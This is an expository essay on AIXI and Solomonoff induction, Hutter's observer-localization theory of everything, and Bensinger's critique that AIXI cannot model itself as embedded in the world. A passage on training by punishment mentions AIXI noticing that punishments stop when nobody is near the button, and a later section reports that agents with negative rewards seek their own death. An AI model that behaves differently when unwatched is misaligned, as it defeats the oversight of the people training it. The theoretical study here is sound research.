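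Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and action 0 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. The other reverses the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both, and it can't correct a mistake.

In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions earns a reward, and the agent can only try them one at a time. If the right action takes 20 bits to specify, the agent may need about a million attempts. For a predictor whose data come from a source that takes 20 bits to specify, the limit on the total squared error is only about 7. Hutter therefore proves a weaker property for AIXI, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

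AIXI can act, so it can observe things that Solomonoff's predictor might never observe, but it won't necessarily investigate them. It will open the cupboard to check for a teapot if doing so raises its expected reward. If opening the cupboard loses it some reward and the contents make no difference to later rewards, AIXI leaves the cupboard shut, and the probability it assigns to the teapot still depends on the lengths of the programs.

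### Percepts, hidden states and the agent's own actions

Solomonoff's predictor scores badly only if its forecasts are poor, but AIXI is scored on reward, so an agent in Hutter's hell can forecast every percept perfectly and still score 0. Rewards are part of the percepts, though, so AIXI's score, like the predictor's, depends only on the stream.

Its hypotheses can describe much more. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses a definition of environments that includes those the agent observes only in part. A program for such an environment can represent rooms, other people and events that nobody sees. The lamp example shows that even a very simple stream can require a program with a hidden state, although that state is only one bit, which is far less than a description of a room with a lamp in it.

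The formalism also does not settle what its user should believe about the environment. Hutter writes that a probability distribution over environments can mean either that the environment behaves randomly or that it is deterministic and we have only partial information about which environment it is. In the 2000 paper, he adds that the choice between these interpretations makes no difference to what follows. Similarly, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses the same definition for the true environment and for the agent's subjective model of it.

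The treatment of actions makes AIXI Cartesian as well. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to percepts given actions, and *On the Computability of AIXI* emphasises that they are not joint distributions over both. A program can describe the robot's arm and even the case of the computer that controls it, but it can't describe the next action as something this computer produces, because the action arrives on a tape from outside. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason. It treats its own policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment.

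Suppose the eighth press blows a fuse and cuts the power to AIXI's own computer. A program in the mixture can predict that all later percepts will be 0, but AIXI still plans the best action for each of those later cycles, as if it could still act. In some later proposals, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent predicts its own actions together with its percepts.

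### AIXI as an upper limit

Theorists now use AIXI as a formal upper limit of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind with Hutter among the authors, describes a continuum of intelligence from systems at about the level of a median human, through systems that outperform large groups of experts at almost everything, to AIXI. The report measures intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but that doesn't guarantee it the highest reward in every environment, and a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark.

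Genewein and colleagues describe an environment in terms that suggest a world. It has a state that changes over time and in response to actions, a way for the agent to perceive that state, and a reward function that depends on changes in the state. They say that AIXI plans with its mixture of environments as a "world model" (their quotation marks). But the Legg-Hutter score counts only rewards, so, like the log loss, it doesn't depend on whether an agent has a description of a world.

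They also acknowledge that practical algorithms have been hard to derive from the theory. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't directly work out how to build a modern engine. They concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They mention a different universal machine as one remedy, and think this choice may matter in practice.

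## Hutter's argument of 2009 and 2010 that a complete theory of everything must include the observer

In Solomonoff's theory and in AIXI, a program outputs percepts. Before Hutter built AIXI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had applied the same mathematics to programs that output the whole history of a universe, including any observers in it. Hutter later argued that such a program predicts nothing for an observer without a second program that finds the observer in the universe and extracts their percepts. Together, the two programs form a physicalist hypothesis because they describe a world and locate the reasoner in it.

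### One short program for every universe

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible (that is, computable) universe on a big computer. Each universe evolves in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The program for a universe prints these states in order, beginning with the big bang.

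The Great Programmer makes the programs take turns, because many of them never finish and would block the rest. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of what remains, and so on. Program 20 gets only about one step in a million, but every program keeps running, so the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants don't notice the delays, because their clocks are part of the computation.

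Schmidhuber claims that computing all these universes takes less information than computing one of them. The same is true of numbers. A one-line program can print every number with a thousand digits, but a program that prints one particular patternless number has to contain nearly all its digits. Most universes are patternless too. Schmidhuber's machine uses three symbols, and by his count fewer than one history in 59,049 has a program more than ten symbols shorter than the history. Even a universe with simple laws needs a long program if random events happen in it, because the program has to specify the outcome of each event. The program that computes every universe doesn't have to specify any outcomes, because each of them occurs in some universe.

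*Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) objects that a computer generating every universe would seemingly have to be several times larger than the universe itself. But Schmidhuber measures only the length of the program and sets no limit on the Great Programmer's computing time.

Schmidhuber then asks whether a short program runs our own universe, and answers by applying the universal prior to whole histories. His string represents an entire universe, as Carnap's did, rather than a reasoner's evidence, as Solomonoff's did. Our history so far is regular enough for a fairly short program to have produced it, and short programs contribute most of a string's prior probability. Schmidhuber concludes that our program is probably short and that our future should stay partly predictable.

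In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which followed in 2000, Schmidhuber asks, "In which universe am I?" If several possible histories contain the same observer, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the observer lives in a given one is proportional to that history's prior probability. Schmidhuber calls each choice of prior a theory of everything. He finds the "speed prior" most plausible, which favours universes that a short program can generate quickly. From it he predicts that the timing of neutron decay follows a simple pattern that nobody has found yet, because no finite program could generate endless true randomness.

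This formula gives the probability of a universe but not the observer's location in it. A history of our universe contains billions of people who see different things, and none of them could work out from the history alone what they will see next. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with discussing observers but says that the discussion stayed informal.

### A universe that contains everything

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010), first circulated in late 2009, begins with a sequence of world models. A young child believes it is the centre of the world, at coordinates (0, 0, 0). The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre, and the heliocentric model makes the Earth the third of eight planets. In modern cosmology, the Sun is one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. Multiverse theories add other universes, often with different properties.

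Each enlargement also raises a question that the smaller model didn't, such as why we are on this planet and not another. For a long time, better predictions outweighed this drawback, but Hutter argues that eventually they no longer do. He discusses the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes with different properties. That theory can explain why a universe like ours exists somewhere, but it predicts little about what we will measure unless we also specify which universe is ours.

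Hutter's extreme case is the "All-a-Carte" universe, the endless string made by writing the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary without gaps. It begins 11011100101110111. This is the binary version of Champernowne's number, and it contains every finite pattern of 0s and 1s. If our universe is finite and someone could record all of it, from beginning to end, as a detailed three-dimensional film, the film would be a very long binary string and would appear somewhere in the All-a-Carte universe. A very short program can print the All-a-Carte string, and therefore prints a perfect description of our universe as part of it.

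This description is useless for prediction. In the long run, every pattern of a given length occurs equally often in the string, so if an observer looks up all the places where its past percepts occur, half of them continue with a 0 and half with a 1. To predict what comes next, the observer would need to know which place is its own. In Hutter's example, someone who knows that they are at the centre of the universe 001011011 can predict seeing 0010 on the left and 1011 on the right.

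But stating where something appears takes about as much information as stating the thing itself. If a film of a million bits is read as a number, the film appears no later than when the counting reaches that number, and writing down that position takes up to about 1,000,020 bits. Some films appear earlier by chance, but there are so few short positions that fewer than one film in a thousand can have a position more than ten bits shorter than the film.

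Schmidhuber's program for all computable universes has a milder form of the same problem. Hutter says the theory that all computable universes exist is, by itself, a theory of nothing. To predict anything with it, we have to specify our universe by giving the program that generates it, and physicists were already looking for that program.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

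Hutter's remedy is observer localization, the part of a theory that says where in the described world the observations are taken and how. He calls a theory that includes it a complete theory of everything and defines it as a pair of programs, q and s:

UTM(q) = u and UTM(s, u) = o.

UTM is a universal Turing machine. Program q prints the universe u, including its initial conditions and everything that follows from its laws. Program s contains one observer's location, orientation and powers of perception. It can read any part of u, and it prints that observer's percept stream o. Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about how to model people. An electron appears in the percept stream only through the picture of an instrument that detects it.

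Hutter then considers all pairs whose percept stream agrees with the observer's actual percepts so far. From these he selects the pair with the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s).

To forecast, we let the two programs run on past the present.

Imagine a street with 1,024 lamps. Lamp 1 is lit every second, lamp 2 every two seconds, lamp 3 every three seconds, and so on. Suppose program q computes the whole street and takes 40 bits. A camera watches one lamp and reports 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is dark. Program q alone can't predict the camera's reports, because some lamps will be lit in the next second and others won't. Program s supplies the number of the lamp, which takes 10 bits. If the camera's first three reports are 0, 0, 1, it must be watching lamp 3, and q and s together predict 0, 0, 1 for the next three seconds. The observer can thus learn its location from its percepts,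 just as it learns the laws of its world.

The All-a-Carte universe has a very short q, but its s has to contain the whole film of our universe. The sum of the two lengths is therefore enormous, so the rule rejects the All-a-Carte universe.

### The cost of finding one person

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to find one person in our universe. He assumes 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each, and multiplies by three to include stars that have already died. We can number the stars by date of birth, and then the planets and the people in the same way.

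| To pick out | Among | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 × 10^22 stars | 75 |
| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |

The total is 111 bits. For comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectures that the shortest such program might be only a tenth as long, but even then the 111 bits would add less than 1% to its length. Hutter concludes that theories with very large universes are acceptable even though they put us in a random place, because their gain in predictive power far outweighs the extra bits needed to locate the observer.

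The estimate leaves out the instructions s needs for recognising stars, planets and people before it can count them, since nothing in the output of q is labelled "star" or "person". Hutter mentions that we could give the observer's coordinates in space and time instead, which he says would take more bits but still very few. The visible universe is about 93 billion light years across and 13.8 billion years old, so specifying a point in it to the nearest metre and second takes about 330 bits. A universe a billion times wider would add only about 90 bits.

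Coordinates alone don't specify how s should read a camera's signal from the particles at that point. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, which builds on Hutter's argument, cautions that s may have to perform complicated calculations on the data rather than just copy out a piece of the universe's string. Hutter gives no figure for this part of s, so 111 bits is an estimate of the length of an address, and the length of the whole program s remains unknown.

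What counts as the observer's experience also affects s. Hutter suggests that a human's percept stream could be the signals in the optic nerve and other sensory nerves. Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. In his view, s should therefore extract the state of the whole brain. This changes what s must do but not the laws of physics in q.

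### Planets and random events

Hutter applies his rule to the dispute between the geocentric and heliocentric models. He takes as data all the astronomical tables available in 1600 and ignores every other experience. The geocentric model describes what people see from the Earth fairly directly, so its s is simple. In the heliocentric model, s also has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fit the tables perfectly, we should prefer the heliocentric one exactly when

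Length(q of geocentric) − Length(q of heliocentric) > Length(s of heliocentric) − Length(s of geocentric).

As an invented example, suppose the heliocentric q is 2,000 bits shorter and its s is 700 bits longer. The heliocentric theory is then 1,300 bits shorter in total. Real models make mistakes, so Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects every wrong bit. In his view, this makes the heliocentric model clearly superior, because it is also more accurate.

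Random events need a similar correction. If the theory gives only probabilities, Hutter minimises

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|,

where Q and S are the probabilistic versions of the two programs and P(o) is the probability that they give to the actual percepts. The last term is the log loss, which is also the number of bits needed to specify what happened. In his example, the percepts are the binary digits of π. A theory that treats them as fair coin tosses is very short but costs one more bit for every digit. A program that calculates π is longer but has no such cost. If the programs take 10 and 100 bits, the second theory is shorter overall once there are more than 90 digits.

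Quantum theory makes this last term huge, and Hutter notes that finding a hidden pattern of the kind Schmidhuber predicts would greatly shorten the complete theory. But the term includes only randomness that affects the percepts, because P(o) sums the probabilities of all the universes in which the observer would have seen the same thing. If an atom decays in a distant galaxy and the decay never affects the camera, the theory doesn't have to record when it happened, although a program that printed the entire history of our universe would.

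### Ockham's razor from a random choice of universe

Hutter offers a proof of Ockham's razor, in the sense that the simplest theory that fits the observations is the most likely to predict correctly. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that ours is a random one. Every program up to a length limit L is equally likely to generate our universe, and L then grows without bound. He calls this the universal self-sampling assumption. To simplify the proof, he considers only observers who see their whole universe, so s just copies u.

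The proof counts programs up to a length limit. Adding meaningless bits after the end of a program doesn't change the universe it prints, so a short program has many more padded versions within the limit than a long one. Suppose the shortest program that fits the past and continues with rain tomorrow has 1,000 bits, and the shortest that continues with sunshine has 1,010. If the limit is 1,020 bits, the rain program has about a million padded versions and the sunshine program about a thousand. Raising the limit increases both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1. Hutter cites a theorem that the total number of programs that fit is not much larger than the number of padded versions of the shortest.

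Most of the programs in this count are nearly as long as the limit allows, so the assumption does not explicitly favor short ones. Rain is still about a thousand times as likely as sunshine. As L grows, the probabilities approach those of M.

The result depends on treating programs of equal length as equally likely. Hutter points out that we can vary the probabilities of different lengths a good deal without changing the conclusion, but he still chooses uniformly among programs of the same length. The definition of M makes the same assumption by using a fair coin, which Sterkenburg replaced with a biased one. Someone who doubts that shorter programs deserve more belief can therefore doubt the uniform choice too.

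The proof also leaves out the observer's location, since s only copies. Hutter's list of assumptions adds that the observer's program is random too. Some locations are then more likely than others. In binary, the star numbered 2^70 is a 1 followed by seventy 0s, which a program can express much more briefly than a typical star number of similar size. A random program is therefore much more likely to pick out that star than a typical one. Hutter contrasts his assumption with the anthropic version, in which you are equally likely to be any human observer. His version avoids the question of who counts as an observer, because it samples from all locations, "living or dead".

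### What Hutter assumes about the world

Hutter describes his theory of knowledge as "spartan". In it, the only observation is a string of bits that grows with time, and all higher-level accounts of what exists are constructed from that string and are pure "imagination". Although this sounds phenomenalist, the assumptions he lists at the end of the paper include an objective world that doesn't depend on any particular observer in it. He also assumes that this world is computable and that the observer is a computable process inside it.

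These statements are compatible if the remark about imagination concerns the information an observer has and the assumption of an objective world concerns what exists. An observer could build its picture of the world entirely from percepts, and the picture could still be true. But the selection rule doesn't depend on that assumption. Someone who rejected the assumption could still search for the shortest pair that fits their percepts, and would find the same pair and make the same forecasts.

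Hutter writes that one might try to argue that a non-trivial q in the best pair is evidence of an objective reality. A trivial q might print only 0s, and s would then have to generate the percepts by itself. If the best pair instead had a rich q and a short s, the percepts would seem to come from a world much larger than the observer's view of it.

### The same percepts from a different pair

The problem with this suggestion is that we can move work from one program to the other while adding little to their total length. In the street example, we can combine q and s into a single program by adding a fixed instruction to run q and pass its output to s. The combined program prints the camera's reports directly, and we can use it as either half of a new pair. All the pairs in the following table give the same reports.

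| What q prints | What s does | What there is, if we believe q |
|---|---|---|
| The whole street | Reads lamp 3 | 1,024 lamps |
| Only 0s | Computes the street itself, then reads lamp 3 | Nothing of interest |
| The camera's reports | Copies them | A stream of reports |
| All computable universes | Finds the street, then reads lamp 3 | A multiverse |

The total lengths of these pairs differ only by the cost of a few fixed instructions, such as "ignore q" or "copy". (For reports as simple as these, a program that just repeats 0, 0, 1 would be shorter than any of them, but the same rearrangements are possible for a stream that really does need the street.)

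Hutter himself proves the case in the last row. He shows that if (q, s) is a complete theory, replacing q with the program for all computable universes and moving the old q into s adds only a constant to the total length. He uses this to show that the theory of all computable universes, once completed, is nearly as good as any theory physicists might find. But the same step moves all of the physics into the observer's program. If the physics can be in either program with almost no change in total length, its presence in q is weak evidence for an objective reality.

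The rule asks for the shortest pair, so on a given machine even a difference of one bit settles the matter. But the result can vary between machines. Suppose the physics takes 16,000 bits and the localization takes 400. On one universal machine, moving the physics into s lengthens the pair by 15 bits, so the best q contains the physics. On another machine, which has a convenient command for simulating a universe inside s, the move shortens it by 5 bits, and the best q prints only 0s. Whether q is trivial can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of machine, however much data arrives, and so can the odds on the unobservable teapot.

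Leuenberger proves a closely related result. In his setup, one random program generates a sequence of mental states and another gives the position of the observer's present state in that sequence. He shows that the probabilities of all the program pairs that produce a given state add up, within a constant factor, to the probability that a single random program produces it. His proof uses the same two steps, combining a pair into one program and splitting one program into a pair.

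A more promising version of Hutter's suggestion would ignore the split and examine the combined program. If the shortest program for a percept stream has to compute a world before it can print the percepts, it does so wherever we draw the line between q and s. Leuenberger assumes, without proof, that the shortest description of a human mental state generates the whole history of the universe along the way. He puts the memory capacity of a brain in the petabyte range, so a randomly assembled mental state would take a description of about that size. He argues that the state of a person who really lived has a far shorter description, which consists of the laws of physics and a program that locates and extracts the state. For simplicity, he assumes that physics is deterministic. If it isn't, the description must also include the random events that helped to shape the brain.

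Another possible remedy is to consider many observers at once. Suppose a thousand cameras film different parts of the same world, and each needs its own s. With the figures above, one shared q and a thousand short programs s take 416,000 bits. If q is trivial, every s must contain the physics, and the total is 16.4 million bits. An ordinary change of machine would not make up that difference. On this approach, the objective world is what many observers' theories have in common.

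But this requires someone who has all thousand streams and chooses to explain each one separately. Hutter's rule is for a single observer, who learns about other people only through its own percepts. If that observer merged the thousand recordings into one stream, a single s could compute the physics once and then output what every camera recorded, and q could be trivial again.

### A pointer to the observer

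Hutter's argument shows that a description of a world can't predict what an observer will see without a pointer to that observer. This doesn't make the world subjective. A sailor needs to know which harbour he is in to use a table of the tides along a whole coast, but the tides don't depend on him. Similarly, two cameras that watch lamps 3 and 7 need different complete theories, but both theories can include the same description of the street. The word "subjective" in Hutter's title therefore describes the complete theory, which is specific to one observer. That observer can be a camera, so it doesn't have to be conscious.

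Philosophers draw a similar distinction without programs. *Against Self-Location* (2024) uses the term "centered world" for a possible world paired with a centre, which can be a place, a time or a particular observer. Hutter's u is like the world and his s is like the centre, except that s must also specify how the observer perceives.

Cosmologists face the same problem when they test theories of very large universes. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) explain that such theories give "third-person" probabilities for the state of the universe, while experiments test "first-person" probabilities for what we will observe. To get first-person probabilities from third-person ones, they propose that an observer should reason as if chosen at random from all the observers, each at a particular instant, who have exactly the same beliefs about themselves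 and their surroundings. They also give more weight to a possible universe if it contains more such observers.

This can lead to very different odds from Hutter's. Suppose two universes are otherwise equally likely, but one contains a single observer in your state, and the other is a thousand times larger and contains a thousand of them. Azhar and colleagues make the larger universe a thousand times more probable. Hutter's rule makes it about a thousand times less probable, because a pointer to any one of the thousand observers takes about 10 more bits. M adds up the weights of all thousand pointers, which makes the two universes about equally probable. So agreeing that a theory needs a pointer doesn't settle how to assign probabilities to the places it might point to.

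Hutter has kept this position in later versions of the argument. His short conference paper *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011) claims that including observer localization is both necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing. His book chapter *The subjective computable universe* argues that viewing the universe as a computation reveals the problem with overly large universes and also provides the solution. His 2018 talk at the Perimeter Institute has the same title and abstract as the 2011 paper.

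The argument has drawn little published criticism, but Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, questions the kind of objective world that Hutter assumes. He argues that quantum theory gives reason to doubt that a physical theory must describe how a unique external world evolves, since it suggests that measurements don't always reveal properties that already existed.

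## The charge that AIXI cannot place itself in the world, from 2014, and the attempts at repair

In Hutter's complete theory, one program specifies where the camera is in the world, but not where the computer is that receives the pictures, makes the forecasts and chooses the actions. In 2014, Bensinger argued that a reasoner built on Solomonoff's mathematics can't represent this computer as its own, and that a real machine of this kind might destroy itself as a result. He named three symptoms: the machine would expect its percepts to continue forever, see no point in improving its own hardware, and care only about its percepts. The first two concern the machine's beliefs, and the third concerns its goals.

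### A bridge rule that never changes

A bridge rule states which physical events correspond to which percepts. A person's might be that they see red when certain cells in their visual cortex fire. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI's only bridge rule is that it perceives n when the environment program prints n, and it can't revise this rule. If a program prints a 4, AIXI can test whether the 4 was correct. But it can't consider the hypothesis that perceiving a 4 is the same event as the bits 000110100110 appearing somewhere in the world the program describes.

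Bensinger wants a reasoner that compares many bridge rules, each tied to its physical hardware, and learns which is right. In his example, someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study what it does to other people's brains. They can then predict roughly what it would do to them, using what they know about how their own brain relates to their experiences. Similarly, a robot with a bridge rule for its own chip could watch a magnet corrupt another robot's memory and expect a magnet to do the same to its own. One participant in the online discussion added that such a reasoner could treat any event in its memory as an observation, which would help it make sense of a newly installed sensor.

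AIXI's fixed rule is less restrictive than it sounds, because it concerns only the output tape. One program can simulate a computer and print a 4 whenever 000110100110 appears in the simulated memory, and another can print a 4 for a different string. These programs contain different bridge rules, and AIXI drops any program that predicts wrongly. Hutter's program s, which extracts the percepts from a simulated universe, is a bridge rule of this kind.

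Bensinger's alternative, which he describes only informally, favours simple universes with simple bridge rules. This is close to Hutter's rule of minimising the combined length of q and s. Leuenberger's result about pairs of programs suggests that such a prior would give every percept stream the same probability as before, up to a constant factor. The fictional defender of AIXI in the dialogue objects that nobody has proved that the new prior would do better, and Bensinger accepts this as a reasonable worry.

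A rule inside a program can therefore link percepts to simulated hardware, but it can't represent the fact that the calculation now weighing the program runs on that same hardware. If the missing bridge rules cause AIXI trouble, we should expect the trouble to involve the agent's calculation more than its percepts.

### The anvil

Suppose someone runs AIXI on a computer with unlimited power and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Bensinger attributes this to AIXI's hypotheses, all of which continue the percept stream forever. AIXI considers what it might observe after the impact, but never that its observations might stop.

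Bensinger argues that it would not help to let programs halt, or to add a symbol for death to the usual 0 and 1 and remove any program that prints something else after it. An instruction to halt takes extra bits, so for every program that fits the past percepts and halts after the anvil falls, a shorter one fits them equally well and continues. AIXI has never died, so none of its percepts count against the shorter program. He makes the same argument about a stream that goes permanently blank, since a program that prints the same percepts and then garbage would be shorter.

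The defender points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor expects 2, then 0, then perhaps 0 forever. Bensinger agrees, but replies that an agent's percepts on the way to a cliff don't look like a countdown. The agent has seen every run of 0s eventually give way to a 1 and every punishment stop. Someone whose toaster burned and cut them in bizarre ways one morning, he says, would hardly conclude that the universe would end if they tried to make toast again.

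Bensinger also published comments from several anonymous AIXI specialists. One of them sees no real difference between the end of all observations and an endless "black" percept with a fixed reward, which could be neutral or the worst possible. AIXI's hypotheses include an endless percept of this kind. Suppose 100 cycles remain, each normally brings a reward of 1, and AIXI assigns a 30% probability to permanent blackness with no reward after the anvil falls. Dropping the anvil then lowers its expected reward by 30, whether the blackness counts as death or as an uneventful afterlife.

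The specialist adds that any learner might drop the anvil before learning that this is a bad idea. Commenters agree that this is a general problem with learning by trial and error when some mistakes are irreversible, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell. One says that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched over them. Bensinger replies that people also learn from seeing others die. AIXI can see anvils crush other robots too, so the question is whether its programs would predict the same result for its own camera.

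### When an ending costs extra bits

Bensinger's length argument works for programs that describe only percepts. The earlier program that prints alternating 0s and 1s needs about 20 more bits to stop after percept 648,213, because it has to include that number. The version that never stops therefore has about a million times the weight of the version that does, and no percept before the stop can change this ratio.

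The argument doesn't work the same way for programs that already simulate the camera. The following four programs make the same forecasts until the anvil falls on the camera.

| How the program produces percepts | What it prints after the impact | Does an ending need extra code? |
|---|---|---|
| It continues a pattern without simulating a world | More of the pattern | Yes |
| It draws the view from a point in a simulated room | More views from that point | Yes |
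| It reads the voltage on a simulated camera's cable | 0s forever | No |
| It searches the simulated room for a working camera and copies its signal | Nothing | No |

The last two programs need no rule about death. They compute what an anvil does to glass and metal, and their output changes as a result. To make the third program print pictures after the impact, we would have to add code that exempts this one camera from the laws of physics.

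The second program also simulates the room, but it continues as if nothing had happened. Which program has more weight depends on the earlier percepts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the instructions for drawing the view take 350 bits and those for reading the cable take 400. At first, the program that draws the view is 50 bits shorter. Then dust settles on the lens, the picture becomes grainy whenever the camera warms up, and a loose plug blanks it for a second. The program that reads the cable predicts all this from the physics it already contains. If the program that draws the view needs 60 extra bits for each of these effects, its instructions grow to 530 bits, and its weight is now smaller than the other program's by a factor of 2^130.

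So an agent can get evidence about its camera's destruction from minor faults that it survives. The defender in the dialogue suggests a similar training programme, in which engineers make many barely safe changes to AIXI's hardware and let it observe the results. Bensinger objects that this would teach AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, and that AIXI would notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button. This is a good objection to training by punishment, but it is weaker against learning from dust and loose plugs, which affect the picture whether or not anyone is watching.

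Another problem with the length argument is that how much an ending lengthens a program depends on the universal machine. On the toy machine described earlier, the input for "0, 1, 0 and then nothing more" has three bits, the same as the input for 0 forever. One commenter defends Bensinger's claim by noting that we can delete a Turing machine's halting state and redirect every step that led there, which leaves a smaller machine with the same output so far. But AIXI measures the length of programs for one fixed universal machine, and removing an ending from such a program can make it longer, as with the exempted camera.

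For Solomonoff's predictor, a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors, but an agent might not survive the first one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and they describe unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically. So there may well be a machine on which AIXI drops the anvil, but the fact that its hypotheses predict percepts doesn't by itself show that there is one.

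### Missing probability as the chance of death

The program that searches for a working camera has no halting instruction, so after the impact it searches forever and prints nothing more. Its weight counts toward the missing probability, as the weight of input 000 does on the toy machine. So AIXI's standard list of hypotheses already includes streams that end, as a commenter on the dialogue noted.

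Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that we can interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that, for agents that maximise expected reward, this is equivalent to the more familiar way of representing death, as a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0. This equivalence supports the specialist's claim that a permanent black percept can stand for death, at least if its reward is 0.

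Death has a value of 0 because AIXI's equation multiplies each possible future's rewards by the probability of its percepts, so a future without percepts adds nothing to the sum. Whether the agent prefers death therefore depends on where zero falls on its reward scale. Suppose an agent can either live for ten more cycles, with an expected reward of 0.2 in each, or die at once. Living is worth 2 and dying is worth 0, so it prefers to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the choices of an agent that was certain to live through all ten cycles, because every plan would lose the same amount. But when the agent can die, the subtraction lowers the value of living to −8 and leaves the value of dying at 0, so it prefers to die.

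*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves a general result of this kind for AIμ, an agent like AIXI that knows its true environment. If its rewards range from −1 to 0, it seeks death. An agent that can represent the end of its percepts therefore won't necessarily try to avoid it, and its designers can change its behaviour just by shifting its reward range.

The size of the estimate also matters. Solomonoff's limit on the total missing probability suggests that an agent with a long history would consider its usual actions safe, but it implies little about an action the agent has never tried. In the anvil case, the estimate depends on how much weight AIXI gives to programs like the one that searches for a camera.

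This theory doesn't change what AIXI predicts. It defines death as the end of the percept stream, whether a program simulates a crushed camera or simply stops printing. It also keeps the Cartesian boundary, because no hypothesis has to include the computer that runs AIXI.

### Damage to the calculation

A crushed camera affects the percepts, so AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. Damage to the computer is different. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 by picking up a magnet that would corrupt its memory and make it choose at random for the next ten cycles. In each of those cycles, one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0.

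| Choice | Reward now | Later reward in AIXI's calculation | Later reward on average in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the magnet | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

AIXI picks up the magnet because it expects a reward of 11 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. It will actually get about 6. As with the blown fuse, its expected reward is calculated as if it will take the best action in every later cycle. AIXI can make this mistake even if it knows exactly how magnets affect memory chips.

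The specialist denies that AIXI has a special difficulty with such changes. Suppose that from cycle 718 onward, one action has the effect that another used to have. An environment with this change is still computable, so AIXI adapts after seeing its right arm move instead of its left. It can learn about computable changes to its sensors in the same way.

This reply covers a crossed wire between the computer and the arm. With the magnet, the wire and the arm work correctly, but the computer sends the wrong signal. AIXI's programs receive its actions as outside input, so even a program that simulates the magnet perfectly leaves the later actions unaffected. AIXI would leave the magnet alone if it believed that the magnet makes the environment scramble its actions. That belief would be false but would lead to the right decision. Engineers could teach it by scrambling the robot's signals whenever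 it approached a magnet.

No program in AIXI's list could compute AIXI's actions exactly, because AIXI is incomputable. Bensinger therefore considers AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, which is limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, which is more than 10^300 if l is 1,000. AIXItl is longer than l bits, so it isn't in its own list either. The defender replies that a small program can still contain useful generalisations about a large one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. The specialist also doubts that any agent, including a human, could fully understand its own workings.

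These replies show that AIXI could have a rough model of its computer. According to a commenter who had discussed the problem with him, Hutter expects AIXI to form one by watching itself through its camera, as we see our own hand when we write. The commenter makes an exception for the hardware that produces and stores the action bits, which is the part the magnet damages. Even if AIXI's programs contained a rough forecast of its future behaviour, its equation would not use that forecast, because the equation derives every later action by maximising.

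### One sequence of actions and percepts

A direct remedy is to predict the actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to a single sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. A program has to account for both, so it can simulate a world that contains the robot's computer and read the actions from that computer's output. To choose an action, the agent calculates the probabilities of percepts given the history and the action it is considering.

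Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose a robot thinks the floor is equally likely to be icy or dry, and that it would step forward with a probability of 10% if the floor is icy and 90% if it is dry. When ordinary AIXI considers stepping forward, it still gives ice a probability of 50%. Joint AIXI would count the step as evidence of a dry floor and lower the probability of ice to 10%. This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken that action.

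Many researchers had assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that produces its actions isn't among them, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the actions.

Their test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the only percept is a reward equal to the action. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the actions are. If a program for copying takes 20 bits, the probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence of percepts never falls below about one in a million, however long the sequence. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions, which no computer could generate, that makes this probability fall towards zero. Its predictor then never becomes reliably confident that the next reward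 will copy the action, although a person would notice the pattern at once.

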